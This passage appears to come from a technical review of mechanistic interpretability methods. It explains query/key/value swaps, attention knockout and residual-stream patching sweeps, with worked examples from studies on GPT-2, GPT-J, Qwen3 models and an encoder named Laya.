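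A swap is harder to interpret when it covers more than one layer. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. When they changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 at the last token before the answer, the model chose 15.

Both answers begin with "1", and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit could therefore affect the second digit only through attention from "1" back to the edited token. The model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the edit had changed that one token's cached entries in layers 30 to 35. Swapping all of these entries between the edited and unedited runs swapped the outcomes exactly, as expected.

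The edit lowered the logit difference between "7" and "5" as the second digit from 0.390 to −0.030. A smaller swap, exchanging only the keys and values in layers 32 and 33, produced about 68% of this change in either direction. Swapping the values alone produced about 54%, and swapping the keys alone produced about 14%.

Changing the values in layer 32 changes what the heads there write at "1", which can alter the queries in layer 33. As Huang and Liu point out, the figures therefore don't divide the effect into 54% from content and 14% from a change in where heads attend. They had decided in advance to call values dominant only if values produced at least 80% of the joint effect, and the result fell just short.

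To find the heads that read these values, they created a hybrid run by putting the unedited values back into layers 32 and 33 of the edited run. They then either copied attention outputs from the hybrid run into the edited run (a transfer) or restored the edited run's outputs in the hybrid run (a rescue). Doing this for both layers moved each run to the other's logit difference. This is partly true by construction, because the changed values act only through these outputs.

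The individual heads are more informative. In the table, each row shows a transfer into the edited run, which started at −0.030.

| Output transferred in layer 33 | Direct contribution | Total change | Final logit difference | Answer | Total change with late MLPs held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.123 | 17 | 0.033 |
| The other 31 heads | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 17 | 0.031 |

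Head 26 has a much larger effect than the rest combined, which the answer alone would not show because both transfers restored 17. Its direct contribution is about the same as theirs. Most of the difference comes from the MLPs in the last two layers, which respond differently to what head 26 wrote. When Huang and Liu held those MLPs' outputs fixed, the two effects were almost equal. Although head 26 reads values close to the end of the network, about 85% of its effect here is indirect.

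This result comes from one prompt, which they chose because the edit changed its answer. The gap in log probability between 17 and 15 was 0.39 for this prompt, compared with a median size of 19.8 across 18 prompts. On a new prompt, head 26 still moved the logit difference by about 0.10, but the difference was near 10.9 without the edit, so the answer stayed 17.

### A request, a pointer and a letter

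In a third study, the experimenters chose prompts so that each kind of information would produce a different answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The image enters the model as tokens, so heads compute keys and values for parts of it. Here is an example of the kind of pair they used:

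| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, E | star |
| Donor | circle, F | square, G | heart, H | star, U | heart |

After a patch, the recipient's answer shows what the patch moved.

| Answer | What the patch moved |
|---|---|
| A | nothing that matters |
| B | the request for a heart, which the model then looked up in the recipient's image |
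| C | a pointer to panel 3, where the donor's answer is |
| E | the donor's layout, in which the star is in panel 4 |
| F | the donor's letter in panel 1, the panel the recipient was already reading |
| H | the donor's finished answer |

They first patched the whole residual stream at one token, layer by layer. At the shape word in the question, patches up to layer 15 moved the request. Around layer 20 they moved the pointer, in 36.1% of cases. At the colon after "Answer", where the model has to produce the letter, patches up to layer 20 left at least 99.6% of answers unchanged. In layers 23 to 29 they moved the pointer, with a peak of 78.6% in layer 24, and from layer 30 they copied the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. (How much such a sweep can prove is a separate question.)

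Swapping queries, keys and values separately shows how the request becomes a pointer and then a letter. Gandikota and colleagues selected the heads using one set of pairs and tested them on 500 new pairs.

| Token | Heads | Swapped ingredient | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape word | 8 | queries | B | 81.0% |
| Shape word | 8 | image keys | E | 83.1% |
| Shape word | 10 | queries and image keys | C | 95.0% |
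| Shape word | 16 "binding" heads | image values | A | 95.4% |
| Colon | 16 "relay" heads | values from earlier tokens | C | 87.5% |
| Colon | 32 "gaze" heads | queries | C | 74.0% |
| Colon | 32 "gaze" heads | image values | F | 93.7% |

In the key swap, each head kept its own query but computed its scores for the image tokens with the donor's keys. The query still matched keys for a star, and in the donor's keys the star was in panel 4. The model then answered E, the letter in panel 4 of the recipient's image, so the swap had changed which panel the heads read from but not the content they read there. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set of keys, so the experimenters recomputed the scores separately for each head to keep the swap from affecting the others in the group.

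The query swap was less clean. In 8.1% of cases, the model gave the answer for a pointer instead of a request, because some of these heads are in later layers, where the residual stream at the shape word already contains part of the pointer.

Swapping the binding heads' values had no effect (fourth row), but this doesn't show that the values are unimportant. Swapping these heads' outputs, which consist only of weighted values, moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the values carry a panel's location, which is the same in both images, rather than the letter in it. The gaze heads' image values do carry the letter.

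The binding heads write the pointer at the shape word, the relay heads bring it to the colon through their values, and the gaze heads use it in their queries. When Gandikota and colleagues swapped the binding heads' outputs but kept the gaze heads' original queries, the recipient gave its own answer in 98.4% of cases. The binding and relay heads are therefore signal-writing heads on this task. The gaze heads are closer to readout heads, but late MLPs help turn what they write into a word, and the swap measures only their total effect.

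Four of the 16 binding heads and four of the 16 relay heads are also gaze heads. Binding heads act at the shape word and gaze heads act at the colon, so the same head can write a pointer at one token and follow a pointer at another.

A similar key swap works when the model lists several letters and must track its position along the strip after each answer. Gandikota and colleagues used a donor image in which the last letter the model had written was one panel further to the right. When the binding heads at that letter read the donor's keys, the model skipped the next matching panel in 84.2% of cases. Swapping the keys for the same number of random heads never had this effect.

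The heads played largely the same roles when the question named a colour or a drawn object instead of a shape, but these roles generalised less well to longer answers. When the panels contained three-letter words and the model had to write the word, swapping the gaze heads' image values produced the donor's word in only 1.4% of cases.

### Pointers and addresses in text

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism for questions about what characters in a story believe. In this account, the model keeps two copies of a reference code. One copy is an address, stored with information the model may need later, and the other is a pointer at the token where the model needs that information.

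Suppose a prompt contains a story in which Ana fills a cup with tea and Ben fills a jug with milk, followed by the question "What does Ana think is in the cup?" The residual stream at "tea" holds a code for the first character and object, which serves as an address. Given the question, earlier heads write the same code at the last token, where it serves as a pointer. A later head computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, so it attends to "tea" and copies the value there to the last token. The value carries the information about tea, so the code need not contain any.

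If this account is right, swapping in a query from a run that asks about Ben should lead to "milk", as should swapping in keys from a run in which the two addresses are exchanged. Swapping in values from a story with the same structure but different drinks should produce the other story's drink. The code resembles the position signal that steers the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

Gandikota and colleagues contrast such codes, which depend on the order of mention, with retrieval by content, in which the query holds a description and the head attends to whatever fits it. Their binding heads use both, matching "star" to a panel by content and then writing a location.

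### Reading the same text with opposite effects

A swap or a block can show exactly what a head reads without showing whether the head raises or lowers the right answer's score. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) shows this for Qwen3-14B, which read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 in the prompt. The first letter of a code such as N18.9 indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy compared the model's score for the letter it wrote with its scores for all the others, a version of the logit difference with many wrong answers.

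Eight of the model's 1,600 heads account for much of this choice. Replacing their outputs with each head's average output removed 62% of the preference in the median case. Copying their outputs into the run on another patient's summary restored 67%. Eight randomly chosen heads had no measurable effect in either test.

Saha Roy then blocked individual heads from attending to particular text. Head 11 of layer 30, which affects the choice between two similar codes, attends to earlier mentions of the rejected or neighbouring code, and blocking this attention removed its entire effect. Two heads that help choose the first letter attend to the list entries under that letter. Blocking those entries removed 70% of the effect of head 21 in layer 28, but only 33% of the effect of head 36 in layer 26. Blocking similar text elsewhere removed none of the effect. The abstract's claim that blocking what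 the tested heads read removes their effect is too strong for head 36.

Blocking removes a token's key and value together, so it doesn't show what the head takes from the text. To find out, Saha Roy replaced the most recent earlier mention of the similar code with filler, an unrelated code, or a code from the same clinical area. All three replacements weakened the model's preference by about the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that head 11 uses the identity of the code it attends to.

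Saha Roy also compared the heads that most supported the chosen letter with those that most opposed it. Removing the eight strongest opponents raised the preference by 36%. The top 16 supporters attended to the list entries under that letter 3.5 times as much as the length of those entries would predict, compared with 3.1 times for the top 16 opponents and 0.9 times for random heads. Supporters and opponents thus read much the same text, so they must differ in what they write. The name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 Small are a similar pair.

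### Late layers whose values ignore context

The relay heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and the heads in layers 32 and 33 of Qwen3-4B both use values to pick up information that earlier layers wrote at another token. Deep layers may need this ability less than these results imply. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026), a training study, reports that deeper layers largely benefit when each token has a context-free value vector. This vector depends only on which token it is, so the model can look it up in a table of learned parameters instead of computing it from the residual stream. Earlier designs mixed a context-free part into the ordinary values or used context-free values in all layers, although layers differ in how much context their values need.

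In a layer of this kind, V-composition from earlier layers is impossible. If an earlier head has written $p_j$ into the stream at a source token, the output of a head in this layer no longer includes the term $W_{OV}\,p_j$. A head that attends to "is" in "The Colosseum is in" can retrieve information about the word "is", but nothing that earlier heads stored there about the Colosseum. The head can still use earlier writes to decide where to attend, because its queries and keys still come from the stream, but the value it reads from each token doesn't depend on context.

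Ordinary models may still use this route. A model trained with context-free values in its deep layers can learn to move information between tokens in earlier layers, or to rely more on queries and keys, so good performance after such training shows that the model can do without the route. Swaps in an existing model test whether that model uses it. In Qwen3-4B, the cached values in layers 32 and 33 of 36 mattered more than the keys, at least on one prompt near a tie.

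The two kinds of evidence could also conflict less than they seem to, because a training result reflects performance over a lot of text. Late relays may matter for tasks such as matching a question to one panel of an image and still contribute little on average. One could test this by training the same model with and without context-free values and comparing the two versions on tasks that need a pointer. In the context-free layers, swapping values between prompts with the same source tokens would have no effect, so any difference in what those heads write would have to come from their queries and keys.

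## Blocking attention between chosen tokens

In attention knockout, the experimenter prevents chosen destination tokens from attending to chosen source tokens in chosen layers and measures how much worse the model's answer gets. Only attention moves information between tokens, so this tests whether the answer depends on a particular connection at a particular depth. The method needs only one prompt, while swapping vectors requires a second that differs from the first in the right way.

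### How a knockout works

To block destination $i$ from source $j$, the experimenter sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. This usually happens in every head of several neighbouring layers, called a window. The blocked weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow because they must still sum to one. If the blocked sources $B$ had a total weight of $\beta$, the new weights are

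$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-\beta} \quad \text{for } j \notin B$$

Let $\bar u_B$ and $\bar u_R$ be the weighted averages of $W_{OV}\,x_j$ over the blocked and the remaining sources. Before the knockout the head wrote $\beta \bar u_B + (1-\beta)\,\bar u_R$, and now it writes $\bar u_R$. Its output has changed by

$$\beta\,(\bar u_R - \bar u_B)$$

So the head loses what it read from the blocked tokens and also writes more of what it read from the others. Suppose it gave 80% of its attention to the first token but read almost nothing from it. Blocking that token would make the head's output about five times as large.

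*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the chosen weights to zero after the softmax. The other weights stay the same, and the output changes by $-\beta \bar u_B$, which is close to zero in the example. The drawback is that the weights no longer sum to one, which never happened in training.

The formula for the new weights is exact only in the first blocked layer. In later layers, the altered streams produce different queries, keys and values. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same renormalisation to measure how a model's reasoning depends on earlier steps. It neglects the changes in later steps' keys and values as second-order effects.

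Blocking attention also doesn't remove information that has already moved between tokens. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a knockout that stops answer tokens from attending to an image but keeps all keys and values computed before the knockout. If the question tokens have already attended to the image, the answer tokens can still get information about the image from the question tokens.

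### What a drop proves

If the answer gets worse, the model needed at least one of the blocked connections in that window, unless the growth of the other attention weights caused the damage. Control blocks help rule that out. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from the name of a cultural identity to an item associated with it. It compares this with blocking the same attention from an unrelated identity, and with applying the original block to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

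Even with good controls, the drop after a knockout measures only the total effect of the blocked connection, so a knockout alone can't distinguish readout heads from signal-writing heads.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the information may have moved between the two tokens before or after the window. It may also pass through a third token, as when "in" can't attend to "Colosseum" but can still read what an earlier head wrote at "is".

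Several layers may also read the same information, so blocking attention in only one of them may have little effect. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, blocks attention across windows of three, five or seven layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. A wider window catches more of these cases, but it locates the connection less precisely and disturbs more of the model.

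### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed attention knockout to find out how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They studied a 48-layer GPT-2 (2019) and the 28-layer GPT-J (2021), using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They blocked the last token from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other tokens, which express the relation, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

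Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. Most of the subject information comes from the subject's final token. In GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same if the last token could attend to that subject token but not the others.

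The size of these effects depends partly on whether the first token of the prompt is also blocked. Blocking it lowered the probability substantially, whatever the word was. When Geva and colleagues left it unblocked, the largest effect of blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation tokens fell from about 20% to less than 5%, but the two peaks remained. They attribute the first token's effect to a bias in how such models treat the first position. Blocking an attention sink also increases the other attention weights, which would produce a similar effect.

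The number of layers blocked at once also matters. Blocking the last token's attention to the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 had no visible effect, so someone who tested only single layers could have concluded that the last token never reads the relation. Geva and colleagues suggest that several layers process this information. They also warn that information may leak past a block in earlier layers, which is why they used windows of layers.

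To find out what the last token takes from the subject, they multiplied each attention layer's output at the last token by the unembedding. In GPT-2, the model's answer was the top-scoring token for at least one layer on 68.2% of prompts, mostly in the upper layers where blocking the subject did the most damage. With the subject blocked, this happened on only 30.2%. The attention layers were not simply copying the subject's vector, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to that vector. The layers selected one attribute from many, and wrote it in a form that the unembedding can read. (Causal tracing, another method from that period, looks for where a fact is stored rather than where it moves.)

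Later studies confirm parts of this account. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the method to Mamba, a different type of network, and also finds a drop when it blocks information from the subject in fairly late layers. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) decodes the last token's residual stream in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 16, the top-scoring token was the relation word, such as "religion", on 43% of English prompts. Correct answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, so the two stages seem to overlap.

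Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add most of the information about the subject to its stream in the models they studied, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises newer evidence that several mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer, so the route through the subject's last token may not be the only one.

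### When later tokens stop reading earlier ones

If the last token has collected what it needs by some layer, changing the earlier tokens after that layer should do no harm. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on four models with 32 layers each. Starting at a chosen layer, they manipulated the residual streams of all tokens before the current one in several ways:

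- Freezing gives all later layers the earlier tokens' vectors from the chosen layer, without further processing.
- Noise replaces those vectors with random ones of the same length, or shuffles their entries.
- Skipping attention removes the attention half of every later layer.

The table gives the approximate layer from which each manipulation left accuracy at its normal level.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
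|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Yi-6B | 25 | never | never |
| Questions about a paragraph | Mistral-7B | 30 | never | never |
| Single-digit arithmetic | Llemma-7B | 16 | last 10% of layers | never |

After a freeze, later heads can still read the earlier tokens, but only as they were at the layer where the freeze began. If a model tolerates freezing from layer 15 but noise only from layer 22, it still reads those tokens between the two layers, but the information it uses was already there by layer 15. Only tolerance of noise or of skipped attention shows that the later layers can work without reading the earlier tokens.

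Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the vector at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector at "France" from another prompt. When they did this in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the models answered "Paris". When they did it in the last third, the models still answered "Rome", as they would if information about the country had already reached the last token.

The researchers suggest from these results that a model works in two phases, first gathering information from earlier tokens and then processing it within the current one. This holds only for some tasks and models. Mistral needed earlier tokens until nearly the last layer on paragraph questions, and Llemma fell to chance on arithmetic whenever the researchers skipped attention, even in the upper layers.

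Newer studies find the same general pattern. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping later layers for earlier tokens affects future predictions much less than skipping layers in the first half. *Probe and Skip* (2026) finds that stopping attention updates in deep layers for almost all context tokens has little impact. Like freezing, these experiments test how much more processing earlier tokens need. They don't show whether the last token still reads from those tokens.

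Engineers use this to process long prompts faster. *RidgeFill* (2026) describes a method called POP that skips the last third of the layers for all prompt tokens except the last. Each skipped layer computes its keys and values from the unchanged vector, so the vector is in effect frozen. SwiftKV cuts computation on the prompt by 25% to 50% with little loss of quality, but quality falls quickly beyond 50%, and the model needs additional training.

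*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) goes further and removes prompt tokens from the upper layers, so later tokens cannot read them there. This also requires fine-tuning, and generation can become unstable unless one prompt token stays visible at every layer. These fine-tuned models show that a model can adapt to work without reading earlier tokens in the upper layers, but they are weaker evidence about what an unmodified model does.

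### Copying a name from the prompt

Reading in late layers matters more when the answer is already in the prompt. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, prompts such as "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They blocked the last token's attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. This caused few or no errors in the first half of the model but many in the second half, especially just past the middle and near the end. Around layer 24, between those two regions, blocking did almost no harm on four of the five types of prompt.

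This seems to conflict with the two-phase account, in which models don't use earlier tokens in the upper layers. Differences between the tasks may explain why. A model can turn "Italy" into "Rome" before the last layers, but it may have to attend to "Orwell" in those layers to repeat the name exactly. Answering a question about a paragraph also often requires copying words from it, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found less tolerance on that task.

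He and his colleagues then left the last token's attention unchanged and blocked the other tokens from attending to the name. Almost half the time, the model referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two types of prompt, it often gave a wrong answer. When asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name, it answered "Mouse".

On those two types, the last token's attention to the name fell sharply in the late layers, although He and colleagues had not blocked it. When they restored this attention to its earlier values, almost all answers referred to the right person again. The tokens after a name can't change its key, so they must have affected the last token's query or their own keys, which compete with the name's key in the softmax.

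To check whether these tokens also carry the name itself, He and colleagues let them attend to the name but blocked the last token from doing so. The model then got almost all answers wrong. The other tokens therefore mostly supply a signal that helps the last token attend to the name, which it has to read directly. When a fitting description such as "a physicist" followed "Einstein", the model recovered the name more often, though still in a minority of cases.

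In this experiment, the blocked connections mostly directed attention elsewhere, so a drop after blocking a connection does not show that the answer travelled along it.

### How Laya reads option names

The most detailed recent knockout study is *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), which examines Laya, a small model that doesn't generate text. Laya has 421 million parameters and 28 layers, with 16 heads per layer. Given a text, a question and a list of options, it scores every option in one pass. Each option is a name and a one-sentence description, preceded by a marker token. The model computes each option's score from its marker, much as a language model predicts the next word from the last token. Laya is an encoder, so tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

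The description is supposed to define the option, but Laya often chooses by the name. Khan and colleagues showed this by moving each name to the next option's description, so that "billing", for example, might precede the description of technical problems. They call it the name shortcut when the model picks the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. On 951 questions, the released model used this shortcut 52.7% of the time, and a version they had fine-tuned used it 58.8% of the time. A third version, whose training included names attached to the wrong descriptions, used it 10.9% of the time.

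For the knockouts, they used 320 of these questions, split equally among four sets of options. In the fine-tuned version, blocking each marker from its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut the name shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%. They used two of the four sets to choose which components to study and kept the other two for testing. The table shows the shortcut on these test sets, and accuracy with the original names on all 320 questions.

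| Blocked attention | Layers | Name shortcut | Accuracy, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| marker to its option's name | 12–15 | 65.0% | 90.6% |
| marker to its option's name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| marker to its option's name | 16–19 | 18.8% | 90.0% |
| marker to its option's name | 18–21 | 57.5% | 90.3% |
| marker to its option's name | all 28 | 1.9% | 90.6% |
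| marker to its option's description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| marker to the question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| marker to the text | all 28 | 71.2% | 90.3% |
| description to name | all 28 | 76.2% | 89.1% |

The markers read both names and descriptions in these layers, and the stronger one determines the answer. Blocking the markers' attention to descriptions makes the shortcut more common. Blocking attention from descriptions to names changes little, so the name doesn't reach the marker through the description.

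With the original names, the name and the description agree, so accuracy stays near 90% when either is blocked. On the full set of 951 questions, accuracy was 86.5% with names blocked in layers 14 to 17 and 83.8% with the descriptions deleted from the input. Doing both lowered it to 61.5%, and deleting the descriptions while blocking names in every layer lowered it to 12.7%. The high accuracy with only names blocked therefore doesn't mean the model ignores them on ordinary questions.

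Accuracy also stayed at 90.3% when the markers could not attend to the text in any of the 28 layers. The questions are about the text, so information about it must have arrived by another route. That route could have been the option or question tokens, or two small attention layers after the encoder that the knockout did not cover.

#### Layers and heads

Several layers contribute to the effect. Blocking names in layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut by 41.2 percentage points, and layers 13, 17 and 20 each had an effect of at least 5 points.

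The effect is spread even more widely across heads. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average, one head at a time, and the largest change in the shortcut was 8.8 points. Removing the ten most important heads lowered the shortcut on the test sets from 75.0% to 66.9%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%. Removing 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell, to 41.9%, so those heads do much more than read names.

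Attention to the names predicted fairly well which layers were important, but not which heads were. Across 13 windows of layers, the rank correlation between the markers' attention to their names and the effect of blocking it was 0.73. The windows overlap, so there are fewer than 13 independent measurements. Across heads, the correlation between this attention and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. Head 1 of layer 16 gives the name 74.8% of its weight, more than any other head, but isn't among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Head 4 of layer 15 has the second-largest effect and gives the name almost no weight.

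The two correlations are not fully comparable, because one comes from blocking connections and the other from removing everything a head writes. A head that never attends from a marker to a name could still affect the result by changing the name's vector or where later heads attend. Khan and colleagues did not trace such paths, so their results don't show which of the heads write signals.

#### Restoring clean vectors

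Activation patching gives the same range of layers. Khan and colleagues copied residual-stream vectors from the run with the original names into the run with swapped names, and measured how much of the right option's lead over its best competitor returned. These are the averages on the test sets, where 1 means full restoration:

| Vectors restored | After layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
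|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers before layer 13 has almost no effect, because the names are still swapped and the markers read them again a few layers later. Restoring the names works until the markers have read them, then has less and less effect. Restoring the description, question or text tokens has almost no effect at any layer.

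A probe could identify the option's name from the marker's vector with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 on. Yet blocking attention from the markers to the names in windows within layers 0 to 7 changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. The decision depended on what the markers read in later layers.

#### The other versions and the failed predictions

The knockout worked in similar layers in all five versions of Laya that Khan and colleagues tested. In the released model, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate from 54.1% to 28.1%. In a version trained with misplaced names, the rate was 11.2% on this sample, but it rose to 55.9% when they blocked attention to the descriptions in those layers. A second version trained the same way behaved similarly. Both versions still read the names, and the additional training had mainly strengthened the influence of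 the descriptions.

Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They had expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7, and the ten most important heads to account for at least half of the summed effect of all heads (the actual share was 29%). They had also expected blocking the markers from the text to harm accuracy more than blocking anything within the options. They correctly predicted roughly where restored markers would begin to repair the decision. If they had tested only the layers where they expected the names to matter, they would have found no effect and might have concluded that the markers don't need to read the names.

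The predictions have no independent time stamp, and the results come from one architecture. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, which use four short, familiar sets of options and average 101 tokens. Most of Laya's layers let a token attend only to those within 64 tokens on either side. This window covers most of these inputs but would not cover a long document, where information might have to take other routes.

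## What layer-by-layer patching shows and does not show

In a residual patching sweep, the experimenter patches the whole residual stream at one token after one layer, measures the effect on the answer, and repeats this for every layer and token. The results form a heat map, or one curve per token. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, copying clean vectors into the corrupted run typically restores "Rome" at "Colosseum" in early layers and at "in" in late layers. At some layer in between, the "Colosseum" curve falls and the "in" curve rises, and researchers often say that the information moves from the subject to the last token at that layer.

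A layer-by-layer patching sweep alone can't establish how attention heads read from and write to the residual stream. Part of the pattern in the results follows from the architecture and would appear in any model, and very different arrangements of heads can produce the same curves.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The picture became widely known through *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model from 2019 in which Geva and colleagues later blocked attention, and called their method causal tracing. It takes three runs:

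1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean residual vector at one token and one layer, and measures how much of the probability returns.

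The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt in late layers also raised this probability, which Meng and colleagues considered unsurprising.

They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately, several neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

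### What the two curves measure

Suppose the two prompts differ in a single token, the source, and only heads at the last token read from it. Let $F(E)$ be the restoration when the layers in the set $E$ read the clean source and all other layers read the corrupted one. Then $F(E)$ is 1 if $E$ contains every layer and 0 if $E$ is empty.

When the experimenter patches the clean source vector into the corrupted run after layer $\ell$, the layers up to $\ell$ have already read the corrupted source, and what they wrote remains in the last token's stream. Only the later layers read the clean source. Patching the last token after layer $\ell$ does the opposite. It supplies everything that the layers up to $\ell$ wrote in the clean run, but the later layers read the corrupted source. The source curve $S$ and the destination curve $D$ are therefore

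$$S(\ell) = F(\{m : m > \ell\}), \qquad D(\ell) = F(\{m : m \le \ell\})$$

Both curves have fixed endpoints in every task where the answer depends on the source token. Before the first layer, patching the source turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so $S = 1$, and the last token's embedding is the same in both prompts, so $D = 0$. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so $S = 0$ and $D = 1$. We can therefore learn about the model only from how the curves change between these endpoints.

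When the subject has several tokens, such as "Space Needle", the start of the curves is not fixed in this way, because restoring one token may not be enough. The setup therefore did not guarantee the effect that Meng and colleagues found at the last subject token in layer 15. By that layer, the model had gathered enough information about the subject at that token that restoring it brought back almost half of the lost probability.

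Patching a source token changes the answer as long as some later layer still reads from that token and the answer depends on what it reads. When the effect fades, later layers no longer get enough from the source to change the answer. The information may well still be in the source token's residual stream, because reading doesn't change the stream. In Huang and Chang's vision transformer, probes succeeded on the object's image patches in the final layers, where patching their activations no longer had any effect.

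A destination patch transfers everything that has accumulated at the last token by the patched layer. If the patch restores the answer "Rome", the vector might already contain "Rome", or it might contain "Colosseum", which later MLPs then convert to the city.

### Two heads that read the same token

In an invented example, a model has 20 layers, numbered from 0. At the last token, the only components that read the source are one head in layer 6 and one in layer 14. The experimenter patches each layer's output from the clean run into the corrupted one.

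After layers 0 to 5, neither head has read yet, so the source patch restores everything and the destination patch nothing. From layer 14 on, both have read and the values are the other way round. After layers 6 to 13, only the head in layer 6 has read, and the result depends on how the two contributions combine:

- If they add up, with 0.7 from layer 6 and 0.3 from layer 14, the source patch restores 0.3 and the destination patch 0.7.
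- If either head's reading is enough for the full effect, both patches restore 1.
- If the model needs both readings, for instance because an MLP responds only to the combination, both patches restore 0.

Noising (copying corrupted vectors into the clean run) adds no information in this example. Patching the corrupted source into the clean run after layer 10 gives a corrupted source and a clean last token, as does patching the clean last token into the corrupted run. The share removed at the source is therefore $1 - D(\ell)$, and the share removed at the last token is $1 - S(\ell)$.

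| After layers 6 to 13 | Restored at source | Restored at last token | Removed at source | Removed at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Either reading suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both readings needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reversing the direction of patching swaps the last two cases. If either reading suffices, the source curve falls at layer 14 when clean vectors go into the corrupted run and at layer 6 when corrupted vectors go into the clean run. If both readings are needed, the curve falls at layer 6 in the first direction and at layer 14 in the second. The two heads read in the same layers in every case, so the layer where the source curve falls is not enough to identify the layer of transfer.

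We can read the size of each layer's contribution from the curve only when the contributions are additive. The drop from $S(\ell-1)$ to $S(\ell)$ is then the contribution of layer $\ell$, and $S$ and $D$ sum to 1 at every layer. A different sum is a sign that the layers interact or that the information takes another route.

### A relay through a third token

Now suppose that the head in layer 14 doesn't read the source directly. A head in layer 3 has copied the information to a token in the middle of the prompt, and the head in layer 14 reads it there. The head in layer 6 still reads the source, and the contributions of 0.7 and 0.3 add up as before. Patching clean vectors into the corrupted run restores these shares:

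| Patched after layers | Source | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6–13 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 14–19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

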